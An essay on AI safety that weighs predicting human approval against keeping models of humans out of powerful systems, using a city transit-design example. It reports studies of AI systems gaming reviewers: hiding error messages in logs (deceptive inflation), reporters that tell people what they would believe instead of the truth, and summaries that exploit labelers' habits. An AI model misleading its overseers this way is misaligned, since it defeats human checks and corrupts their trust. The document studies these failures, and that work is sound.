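# Predicting Human Approval While Keeping AI Systems Free of Human Models

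## The two proposals and where they conflict

Approval prediction uses machine learning to estimate whether people would approve of what an AI system proposes to do or make. Some AI safety researchers would use a learned model of human judgement to filter the plans or designs another system produces, so that people review only those the model predicts they would accept. Others want powerful AI systems to contain as little information about human psychology as possible, because such information makes it easier to deceive and manipulate people. The two proposals conflict because people sometimes approve of bad things. A model that predicts their approval accurately must also predict these mistakes, and the better it does this, the more information it contains about what would fool them.

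### Automated development and the shortage of reviewers

The case for predicting approval grew out of a view of how advanced AI will come about. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a chip. Drexler named this Comprehensive AI Services and argued against the common assumption that very capable AI would arrive as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become smarter. Developing new services is one of the jobs these systems do. AI can take over the tasks that make up AI research a few at a time, so the research can speed up a great deal without any one system having to modify itself.

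Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. A translation system takes in text and produces text, and it uses all its broad knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives to translate better. On this view, broad knowledge, including knowledge of people, does no harm in itself as long as the task stays narrow.

In Drexler's account, people can set objectives, assess results, or watch for trouble and step in, all without working inside the research loop, where they would slow it down. That may be enough for basic research on algorithms, but applications that affect the world need much more human judgement, since developing them includes finding out what people want. Easily obtained predictions of human judgement are attractive for such applications. Writing about automated medical research, Drexler suggests that models of human concerns could "focus scarce human attention" on the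 plans that most need it. Such a model can be useful without being very good. Even when its prediction of whether people would approve of a plan is uncertain, it may predict with fair confidence that they would want to be asked, and the system can then stop and ask.

In 2019 the scarcity was mostly a forecast. As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Human review of that code has become the constraint, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported. This is expected from Amdahl's law, since speeding up one stage of a process leaves the next slowest stage to set the pace. On 30 November 2026, the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a similar division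 of labour, in which AI agents write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In some projects the agents also propose and test ideas of their own. Drexler's approval models would partly take over the judging that people still do.

### Systems that do not model people

The strictest version of the opposite proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI. His entry *Behaviorist genie* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI whose builders prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. ("Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited commands.) The AI could still be extremely good with materials and machines.

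Yudkowsky sees two broad ways to keep an AI free of unapproved human models. In the first, the AI detects internally when a problem is about to involve modelling somebody's mind, and passes it to crude models that its builders have approved. In the second, the AI does not improve itself, runs only on algorithms its builders understand, and is shaped by them so that it never becomes very good at modelling humans. The first design might need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a person, including awkward cases where it models something that people merely influence. With the second, the builders would already know what kinds of model the AI uses, and their main job would be to stop it from creating other models of humans.

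In the entry, Yudkowsky allows that the AI might model its programmers' intentions better than anyone else's, provided the model is too poor to be used to manipulate them. So even the strictest proposal leaves room for a small model of a few humans, and somebody has to decide how accurate that model may be. The proposal also demands a lot of human attention. If monitors have to approve each new human-related subject before the AI models it, they need to stay vigilant for as long as it runs, and Yudkowsky worries about an AI that opens a new one every second. At that rate the monitors would face the same shortage of human attention that makes approval prediction look attractive.

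Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make a more modest proposal. They want AI safety researchers to put more effort into methods that work without human models, alongside the methods that depend on them. They especially want engineering proposals that someone could try out and improve, because most of the existing work that avoided human models was theoretical. They suggest that developers make advanced AI less likely to pick up human models by default, for instance by training it in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. They also suggest that researchers build safety tools that make no reference to people, such as ways to measure side effects or contain a system.

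They do not present their arguments as decisive. But they think developers should either model people very well or, if they consider it unwise, not do it at all, so the choice has to come early in a design. They hold this view because they believe a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them.

### The design of a transit system

Both 2019 texts mention urban transport. Drexler lists engineering urban transportation systems among the tasks for which broad knowledge is valuable and, in itself, unthreatening. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a powerful AI system whose builders want it to design a new city's mass transit system. The builders are fairly confident, but not certain, that the AI is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data about a fictitious city and then about stranger ones. The designs look reasonable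 and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant would be more willing to go ahead with the design if the AI had no model of humans.

The *generator* is the system that produces the designs. Suppose it produces two thousand candidate networks overnight and the city's transport board has time to read only ten.

*Approval* is the yes-or-no answer or score a person gives an action or product with limited information and time. In this example, it is what the board says after reading the summaries. The board's *actual preferences* are what its members would want on reflection and with full information, such as after living with the network for ten years. Approval only approximates those preferences. Drexler acknowledges this and warns that systems that provide what people think they want can still have bad outcomes.

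An *approval predictor* is a model trained on records of human judgement to predict, from a description of an action or product, how much people would approve of it. A *screening service* is a separate system that runs an approval predictor on the generator's proposals and passes them, rejects them or flags them for a person. In our city, it would cut the two thousand networks down to ten. In Drexler's sketch of automated engineering, a client explains in ordinary language what they want, and the design system turns this into technical specifications, then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidates. Screening fits after that, before anyone builds anything. It can use a model of disapproval to drop designs whose side effects people would plainly hate, and a model of people's concerns to raise questions the client forgot to ask.

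A *human model* is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, judge or behave, whether developers built it on purpose or the system learned it from data. An approval predictor is therefore a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a highly accurate machine-learned model of people's yes/no approval of described outcomes, which is very nearly what Drexler proposes to build. The generator may contain a human model as well. If it forecasts ridership for a transit network, it has to represent when people travel and how far they will walk to a stop. This is very different from knowing which charts impress the transport board, but the definition covers both. The disagreement is largely about how much of the second kind of knowledge a system can have before it becomes dangerous.

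Let A(x) be 1 if the board would approve design x and 0 if not, let V(x) be 1 if x satisfies the board's actual preferences and 0 if not, and let P(x) be the approval predictor's output. The predictor makes no errors only if P(x) = A(x) for every design. Suppose a network's last trains leave before the hospital's night shift ends. The board sees an excellent average waiting time in the summary and approves the design without opening the timetable. Then A(x) = 1 and V(x) = 0, and an accurate predictor has to output 1. To get such cases right across two thousand designs, it must have learned, in some form, that this board relies on averages without checking timetables.

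The predictor alone cannot identify which approved designs are bad, because it does not model V. A generator that understands transit can identify them, and if it also has the predictor's knowledge of the board, it has what it needs to produce a bad design that looks good. Making the predictor less accurate would not help, because it would then pass some bad designs that the board would have caught.

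How much approval differs from actual preferences depends a good deal on the question and on how tired people are. Claude Code, a coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so developers on their own machines may be more careful. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude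 presents to them, compared with 3% of single commands. A transport board reading ten designs is more like a user reading plans.

Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for many users. The classifier that does the checking blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. It is a kind of screening service, already used on a very large scale. It checks whether an action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and whether the action fits what the user asked for. Unlike Drexler's service, it does not try to predict what the user would click. A perfect predictor of the testers' clicks would have let 910 of the dangerous commands through.

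### Three possible answers

Developers could withhold the knowledge, isolate it, or remove the motive to misuse it.

Withholding means that the generator learns as little as possible about people. It designs the network from figures on population, terrain and cost, and developers don't train it on material about psychology or city politics. If developers apply withholding fully and build no approval predictor either, the board has to sort through two thousand designs itself or ask for fewer.

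Isolation puts knowledge of the board's habits in the screening service and keeps it out of the generator, which contains knowledge of transit. Only proposals and verdicts pass between the two. However, a generator that receives enough verdicts, and can adjust to them, may learn the board's habits from the pattern of passes and rejections.

The remaining answer allows the generator any amount of information about the board, but developers train it so that swaying people doesn't improve its results in training. In one version, Drexler proposes scoring advice by how well things would turn out if the client followed it, with no credit for making the client more likely to follow it.

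Which of these is practical depends partly on what AI systems already contain, and that has changed a lot since 2019. Developers train today's leading models on vast amounts of human writing, and a model cannot predict such writing well without representing the people in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a small example in *The Persona Selection Model*, from a version of Claude that had learned only to continue text. In the story it helped to write, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. David quietly takes advantage of this by giving her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues point out that the model has to represent what Linda and David believe, intend and want in order to write this.

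In Drexler's scheme, an approval predictor was a component that someone would decide to build. A general language model now comes with much of the material for one, whether or not anyone wants it. Withholding would therefore mean training the generator on something other than ordinary human text, or removing the knowledge afterwards. Isolation has the same difficulty, because a city that used one of today's models as its generator would already have a model of people inside the generator before it had built the screening service. Removing the motive is the only approach that doesn't require a generator without this knowledge.

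## What a system must know to predict approval

Developers turn a general language model into an approval predictor by training it on records of actual judgements and deciding how to use the score it outputs. What the model learns about people depends mostly on those records.

### From records to a score

Drexler proposed starting with the enormous amount of existing material about what people did and what others thought of it, from news, court records and moral philosophy to sitcoms and CCTV footage. In much of this material, the judgement comes long after the event. A historian who condemns a railway company knows how the railway turned out, whereas a transport board has to judge an unbuilt network from a summary. A predictor trained mostly on history would therefore learn something closer to people's considered opinion, and would probably predict the board's decisions poorly. Training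 it on the board's past votes would fix that, but it would also learn the board's bad habits.

For hard cases, Drexler suggests a crowd-sourced contest to "fool the AI". Participants try to invent situations where the predictor gets people's reaction wrong, and developers train it on the ones that fool it. This is a sensible way to find the predictor's errors, but the right answer is whatever people actually think. If the predictor rejects a network with a gap in its night timetable and real people approve it, the developers count that as an error and train the predictor to output approval next time.

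The predictor also needs a description of what will happen, which some other system has to supply. Drexler distinguishes predicting whether people would approve of an event from predicting the event itself. Suppose a tunnel in one of the proposed networks would flood cellars in the old town. Even a mediocre predictor would output disapproval for "a tunnel that floods two hundred cellars", but it may well output approval for "a tunnel under the old town", because that description leaves out the flood. A model of the groundwater has to forecast the flood. Drexler concludes that approval models may miss unintended consequences that nobody could predict, but can still be effective against plans whose predicted, intended consequences people would hate. Leaving the forecasts to another system makes the predictor's job easier, since it needs to know very little about tunnels. But if the generator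 writes the forecasts, the screening service depends on the system it is supposed to check.

For the fitting itself, developers often use comparisons, in which a person looks at two items and picks the better one. The standard formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The model gives each design x a score r(x), and

Pr(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))).

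Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For each recorded comparison, training adjusts the model's parameters so that the formula assigns a higher probability to the choice the person made. With enough data, the gaps between scores come to reproduce the recorded frequencies. If the board prefers one network to another in 80 of 100 comparisons, the gap ends up near 1.4, the natural logarithm of 4. Developers call the predictor a *reward model* when they use its scores to train another model or select among its outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots, uses a reward model.

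Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't reveal whether the best of ten networks is any good. To get a yes or no, developers also need some yes-or-no votes, which fix a threshold c:

Pr(approve x) = 1 / (1 + exp(c − r(x))).

A screening service might then pass designs that score above 90%, reject those below 10% and flag the rest for a person to review. Flagging helps when people disagree or waver, but it doesn't catch a bad design that everyone likes, because that design scores high enough to pass.

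### Values, beliefs and mistakes

The board's verdict on a network depends on what its members value, what they believe about the network after reading the summary, and what mistakes they make in reading or reasoning. A predictor may learn something about each. For example, the members might value short waits and a safe journey home for night-shift nurses. After reading the summary, they may believe that trains run all night, because they make the mistake of assuming this whenever the average waiting time looks good.

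Training doesn't separate the three, because developers fit the predictor to verdicts. A vote for a network without night trains looks the same whether the board overlooked the gap or doesn't care about nurses. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that, without further assumptions, a learner can't work out both what people want and how they choose from their choices alone.

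An accurate predictor has to reproduce the board's mistakes, as in the case of the hospital's night shift. Suppose the board has judged 100 networks and we know its actual preferences about all of them. It approves 50 good networks, plus 10 bad ones with a flattering average. It rejects 35 bad networks, plus 5 good ones whose summaries open with a frightening construction cost. A predictor that always outputs the board's actual preference gets 85 of the 100 verdicts right. A predictor that has also learned how flattering averages and frightening costs affect the board gets all 100. Training rewards accuracy on verdicts, so it favours the second predictor, which repeats all 15 of the board's mistakes and approves 60 networks, 10 of them bad.

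The argument applies only to mistakes that follow a pattern. If the members were tired and voted wrongly on a random 15% of networks, nothing about a network would indicate whether they had misjudged it. The best predictor would output about 85% for good networks and 15% for bad ones. With a cut-off at 50%, it would judge networks correctly more often than the board. Random error in human judgement is fairly harmless here because it averages out over many records, but a bias that the reviewers share remains however much data there is.

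### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

Reviewers often go wrong only because they didn't see everything. In Lang and colleagues' mathematical model of this, a reviewer sees an observation o, such as a log file or a summary, and forms a belief about what happened. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the reviewer assigns to s after seeing o. The reviewer judges by the expected value, which is the sum of B(s | o) × G(s) over all possible s. This sum replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula.

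Suppose the transport board deducts one point for each minute of average waiting time and five points if a network has no night trains. Network X has a six-minute wait, and its summary states that trains run all night. Network Y has a four-minute wait and no night trains, but its summary doesn't mention night trains. The true values are −6 for X and −9 for Y, so a fully informed board would choose X about 95% of the time. But when a summary doesn't mention night trains, this board assumes only a 10% chance that there are none. It therefore values Y at −4 − 0.1 × 5 = −4.5 and chooses it about 82% of the time. A predictor trained on many such comparisons would learn a lead of 1.5 points for Y. It would predict exactly how often the board chooses each network, but it would rank the worse network higher.

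If only one in ten summaries that don't mention night service describes a network without it, the board's belief is reasonable until something starts to select for networks like Y. Lang and colleagues show that a reviewer who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system chooses its actions would score it correctly on average, but they call this case unrealistic.

Their own example is an AI agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. The reviewer sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that a failure appears in the log, or it can use a command that suppresses error messages. Drivers alone are worth 1 point. Drivers plus a working CUDA are worth 11, and drivers plus a failed attempt are worth −4, or −5 if the agent hid the error. If the installation works half the time, normal logging is worth 3.5 points on average, and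 the reviewer scores it correctly. Hiding errors is worth 3 points on average, but the reviewer scores it 4.5 on average if they think a log with no mention of CUDA is equally likely to mean that the agent hid a failure or never tried. Normal logging gets the better score only if the reviewer is more than five-sixths sure that such a log means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A system shows it when its behaviour gets a higher score from reviewers than the truly best behaviour would, and also makes them overestimate it more. The definition does not require any intention to deceive. They also define *overjustification*, where a system performs worse at its actual task so that reviewers stop underestimating it. A PhD student does this by spending the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do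 next. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best to reviewers is not the best behaviour, it must show at least one of these faults, assuming that the same events always produce the same observation. The theorem is about systems that developers train on the reviewers' scores, but the predictor already contains the wrong scores before such training starts.

A system with good goals may still have a reason to withhold information from reviewers. In the model Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) present in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, even an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly may suppress information, for instance when the human makes more errors with the full facts than with a simpler choice. To do this well, the assistant needs a good model of the human's mistakes.

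### Correcting for what reviewers believed

Knowledge of reviewers' beliefs also has a protective use. Suppose the city's engineers have the board's votes but don't know the penalty, n, that it assigns to a missing night service. When both summaries say that trains run all night, a network with a four-minute wait leads one with a six-minute wait by 2 points, so each minute is worth one point. Y has the same two-minute advantage over X but leads by only 1.5 points. If the engineers know that the board saw a 10% chance of no night trains because Y's summary didn't mention them, then 0.1 × n must equal the half-point difference, and n is 5. Since Y in fact has no night trains, they can now work out that X is better by 5 − 2 = 3 points, although the board usually voted for Y.

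The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of what the board believed. If the engineers estimate its suspicion at 20%, they get n = 2.5, and X still wins by half a point. At 30%, they get about 1.7, and Y wins. If the board had never considered the possibility of missing night trains, Y would lead by the full 2 points whatever n was, and the votes would contain no information about n.

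Lang and colleagues prove general versions of this. They use the term *ambiguity* for whatever the votes leave undetermined, and show that without it, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. They ran four small tests with simulated reviewers whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training missed the best behaviour in all four. Training that accounted for the reviewers' beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck because their theory predicted ambiguity there.

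Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, because real people don't hold a probability for every possible course of events. The example comes from a 2017 experiment with a simulated hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Developers who know what the evaluators believed can attribute the approval to grasping the ball rather than to placing the hand in front of it.

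Another example is about code review. A reviewer judges several programs and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The verdicts then fit a reviewer who likes vulnerabilities just as well as one who hates them. If developers add a program whose vulnerability the reviewer does spot, the verdict on that program shows whether the reviewer likes or hates vulnerabilities, even though the reviewer still misses the other one. So reviewers need to catch each kind of defect only some of the time, but somebody has to know when they did.

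To apply this, Lang and Forré suggest using a capable general-purpose model both to read everything that happened and to imitate the reviewers' understanding of what they saw. Developers would fit a linear function that reproduces the reviewers' scores from the model's internal activations during the imitation, then apply the same function to its activations when it reads everything. If reviewers only lacked information, developers could produce the imitation by showing the model only what the reviewers saw. If reviewers also failed to understand what they saw, developers could instruct the model to think "like a typical human evaluator", or use an earlier, less capable version in the hope that it misses the same things. Lang and Forré consider this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can answer like a person without representing things internally as a person does, and their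 paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal.

The remedy needs a more detailed human model than the predictor it is meant to correct does. Anyone with both readings of a transit network could compare them to list the defects the board would overlook. A screening service could flag those defects to the board, but a generator could leave them in.

### The human simulator

Developers might try to avoid people's verdicts and instead train a model to answer factual questions about what is going on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why they could still end up with a model of human judgement. In its example, an AI operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, people judge whether the forecast looks good, and the AI searches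 for sequences they would like. Some of these sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

The prediction model must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state to forecast what a tampered camera will show. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, an extra part that uses this state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough that people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in situations people can't follow.

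Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* converts the prediction model's picture of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. In the simple situations, the two give the same answers. When the diamond is gone but the video looks fine, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

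If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them. This is the 85-against-100 problem again, even though the developers asked for the truth. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters fit the training data equally well, and it isn't obvious which one training would find. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses trying to tell them apart by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator always answers yes when the video looks fine, while a direct translator sometimes answers no. But a dishonest reporter could earn the same reward by using the prediction model's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Another approach would be to hide the facts about humans that a simulation needs.

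An approval predictor is a human simulator by design, because its developers want it to output people's verdicts. The transport board could get a second human simulator by accident. Suppose the board found that the predictor predicted approval too readily, and asked for a tool that answers the question "Does this network leave anyone stranded at night?" If the developers trained that tool on the board's answers, it might learn to output what the board would conclude from the summary.

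### Narrow and broad predictors

How much of this applies depends on the task. Drexler thinks the criteria for approval may be relatively straightforward for self-driving cars, and intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. When a car changes lanes, a reviewer with a good recording can see nearly everything that matters. The consequences follow within seconds, and people largely agree on which outcomes are bad, such as hitting a cyclist. A predictor could judge such manoeuvres well with some physics, some traffic law and a little knowledge of what makes passengers nervous. It would learn little about human error, because reviewers would make few errors.

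Dangerous knowledge stays out of a predictor when reviewers can check what they are judging. Checking is easier for many narrow tasks, but narrowness doesn't guarantee it. Grasping a ball is about as narrow as a task can be, and the evaluators still misjudged it from the video.

Predicting approval of a city's transit network requires much more knowledge of people. Residents disagree about fares, noise and whose street should have the station. They also have opinions about which of their neighbours' wishes should count, and Drexler notes that a broad model of approval must account for these opinions too. Some effects take ten years to appear, so the board has to rely on the summary and on its trust in whoever wrote it. A predictor of the board's vote has to represent both. A city could reduce the problem by asking for predictions on smaller questions, such as whether residents would accept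 a 600-metre walk to a stop or a last train at half past eleven. Those predictors would need to know much less about the board, but their predictions wouldn't settle which network to build.

### How much psychology general models already contain

Developers who want a broad predictor can start from an existing language model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 70B on written-out records of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The extra training added parameters equal to only 0.15% of the model's size and took about five days on one processor.

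They then tested the result, Centaur, on participants whose data they had held back. Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choice a participant actually made (a geometric mean, converted from their error measure). Models that cognitive scientists had designed for each kind of experiment assigned it about 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. The original Llama, with no extra training, assigned it about 56%, so a general language model that is old by 2026 standards was already close to the specialists' models. Centaur also predicted people's choices in kinds of experiment that its training data left out, including moral decisions and economic games.

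One of the tests shows a predictor reproducing human error. In an earlier study, participants predicted the moves of either another person or an artificial agent in economic games. They predicted people well and the artificial agent badly. Centaur did the same, with 64% accuracy on people and 35% on the artificial agent. Binz and colleagues present this as a success, which it is for a simulation of human subjects.

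However, *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a platform that reruns published experiments with AI agents in place of the participants, reports that current agents fall short of human behaviour in specific ways. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a similar tool and had twelve social scientists try it. They cite evidence that simulated answers change with the persona in the prompt, the wording of the question and even the order of the options, and they insist that simulations cannot replace human evidence for claims about people. A city that wanted to predict its own board's decisions would still need the board's votes to check the predictions.

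*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts well but disputes that it uses the same mechanisms as a human mind. This hardly matters for a screening service, which uses only the predictions, but it matters a lot for Lang and Forré's remedy, which needs the imitation to resemble the reviewer internally. Lang and Forré had cited an early version of the Centaur work as encouraging evidence.

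Many of the Centaur experiments are about gambling, memory and learning, which differ from the things that sway a transport board. Survey experiments are more relevant because they measure how far people's answers change with what researchers show them. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 of these experiments from the United States, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4, without training it for the task, to answer as a representative sample of Americans would, and compared its simulated answers between the experimental conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. According to the later version in *Nature*, researchers published many of the experiments after GPT-4's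 training data ended, so the model can't have remembered those results.

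## Arguments for keeping models of humans out

A model that predicts how a summary will change people's answers can also help someone pick the summary that changes those answers most. Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons, of widely varying strength, to keep such models out of powerful systems. Some assume only that the system contains information about how people judge, so they apply to any approval predictor. Others assume that it simulates a person in some detail, which most approval predictors don't need to do.

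### Independent audits

A check on a system is an *independent audit* if the system had no information about the check's errors and could not have fitted itself to them. The transport board's review of a network is an audit. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues mainly that this audit becomes less independent if the generator contains a model of the board.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 candidate networks are good, and that when the board reads the summaries, 90% of the good networks and 20% of the bad ones look good to it. The board would then approve of 180 good networks and 360 bad ones, so a network it approves of has only a 1/3 chance (180/540) of being good.

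If the generator has a model of the board, and this raises the share of bad networks that look good from 20% to 80%, then 1,440 bad networks look good. The probability that a network is good, given that it looks good, falls to 180/1,620, or 1/9 (about 11%). A network picked at random has a 10% chance of being good, so the board's reading raises the chance by only about one percentage point.

In general, let g be the share of networks that are good, p the share of good networks that look good, and q the share of bad networks that look good. Then

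Pr(good | looks good) = gp / (gp + (1 − g)q).

The board's approval multiplies the odds that a network is good by p/q, which is 4.5 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. If q reached 90%, the ratio would be 1 and approval would be no evidence that the network is good.

Kumar and Garrabrant express this argument using *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A human model increases the mutual information between the system's outputs and the reviewers' judgement. In the example, this reduces the information that the board's verdict gives about whether a network is good, from about 0.145 bits in the first case to about 0.005 bits in the second.

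A generator that understands both transit and the board could in principle err in the other direction and produce excellent networks that look dull. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this because people judge the sandbox results by how good they look and have no separate measure of how good they are. They compare it to an exam, where the mark reflects a student's knowledge if the student studied the material, but only the ability to pass exams if the student studied just past papers. In the second case, the higher the mark, the less it may have to do with the material.

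The argument depends on two conditions. First, something must favour designs that look good, because information about the board doesn't raise q by itself. Many of the safety methods that Kumar and Garrabrant discuss meet this condition, since human approval is part of the system's objective. They concede that a weaker pressure towards designs that look good exists even without a human model, when engineers reject flawed designs and rebuild the generator. Second, making a bad design look good must be easier than making a good design. This is very likely true of a network that the board judges from a summary, since a pleasant paragraph about average waiting times is easier to produce than a timetable that works. It is false of a mathematical proof that a computer checks line by line.

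Knowledge of people may also improve the designs. If it raised the share of good networks from 10% to about 31%, a network that looked good would again have a 1/3 chance of being good, even with 80% of the bad ones looking good. So the audit argument alone isn't enough to decide whether a city should want a human model in its generator. That depends on whether the model improves the designs more than it improves their appearance.

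OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives a small real example. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write summaries that paid labelers would prefer, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. The labelers strongly preferred the copied summaries, but OpenAI's researchers read both kinds and disagreed. They concluded that the labelers wanted to work quickly and could do so by choosing any summary that copied.

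Further votes from the same labelers would not have exposed the problem. Counting the copied sentences did, as did the researchers' own reading, because the model had not been trained to pass either check. The consequences were mild, since a copied sentence usually stays true. The researchers judged 29 of 30 sampled news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from GPT-2 before this training. But the model needed to know hardly any psychology to get the labelers' approval, because it only had to fit one of their habits.

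### The flipped sign

Developers might have a sound theory of safe AI and still make a mistake in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system's behaviour to depend on what it knows, and expect bugs to change that dependence in unintended ways. If the system has information about what people want, its wrong behaviour may depend on that information too, and they consider this more dangerous than wrong behaviour that has nothing to do with people. They want every design close to the intended one to be safe, because developers may build one of those by accident. Their toy example is an objective with a flipped sign.

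They published this in early 2019, and by September OpenAI had described a real case from its GPT-2 project. In one task, the model continued passages of text, and labelers chose the most positive of four continuations. A reward model learned from 5,000 of these choices. Training then maximised r − βd, where r is the reward model's score, d measures how far the model has drifted from the original GPT-2, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, a model can end up producing gibberish that scores well.

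While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, because if the whole quantity changes sign, it becomes −r + βd, and training rewards drift. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, giving −r − βd, so the model was trained to get the lowest possible score while still writing natural English. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, which OpenAI described as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished.

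A transit generator that contains only geography and costs, by contrast, would fail less offensively. If its engineers flipped the sign on average waiting time, it would design networks with very long waits, which would be useless but not especially offensive. The GPT-2 failure produced text much closer to what people dislike most because the reward model contained information about those dislikes, and the penalty kept the text fluent enough to express them.

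Training with a reward model has a place where a programmer inserts human values with a plus or minus sign in front, and the bug occurred there. This answers the possible objection that the toy example doesn't apply to modern AI systems because they have no such place. The case is much weaker evidence of a danger that nobody could correct, since the researchers found the problem as soon as they looked. Extreme disapproval is easy to notice. A screening service with a flipped sign would send the board the ten networks that residents would hate most, and the board would quickly alert the engineers. A system that acted before anyone read its output could do harm before anyone noticed the error. OpenAI suggested something like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers pull to stop the assembly line, so that any labeler could have stopped the training.

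Kumar and Garrabrant also considered a much worse case, in which developers mean to give an AI a limited task but misunderstand their own design so badly that the AI pursues some objective without limit. If that happened, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer the objective to be something abstract, such as solving puzzles. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposed a similar general principle, that the design of an advanced AI should be far from any design that could produce a "fate worse than death". His example of a worrying design is an AI that contains an exact representation of what humans value, built before anyone is sure how to make the AI pursue it properly. A runaway puzzle-solver might kill everyone to make room for more computers, but an AI that pursued the reverse of human values could have a reason to keep people alive and make them suffer.

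According to this argument, human models make the worst bugs worse without making bugs more frequent. The argument will matter little to people who mainly want to reduce the chance of human extinction, but people who think some futures are far worse than extinction may find it the most important of all.

Kumar and Garrabrant also discuss threats as a risk from bugs. If an AI system accurately represents what people value and acts to protect it, an outsider can threaten those values to get something from the system. Suppose the city's AI runs the trains and is strongly motivated to get night-shift nurses home. A criminal could threaten to cut the power to the night line unless the system handed over the passengers' payment records. Such a threat works only if the system acts to protect the outcome and has the authority to give something up, though it doesn't need to simulate people. An approval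 predictor that only scores descriptions doesn't act to protect anything and has no authority to make concessions.

This seems the weakest of the arguments about bugs. Anyone who cares about something can be threatened, and an AI that didn't care what happened to the nurses would be a poor solution. Presumably the city would also want its AI to refuse such a demand or refer it to people, and an AI that had really learned what its owners wanted would have learned that too.

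### Simulated people and unintended agents

A detailed enough computer model of a person might have experiences. Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for the mistreatment of such beings. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that humans matter morally, so a system that models humans is more likely than other systems to reproduce whatever makes them matter. They accept that this argument depends more than the earlier ones on the system simulating something human-like.

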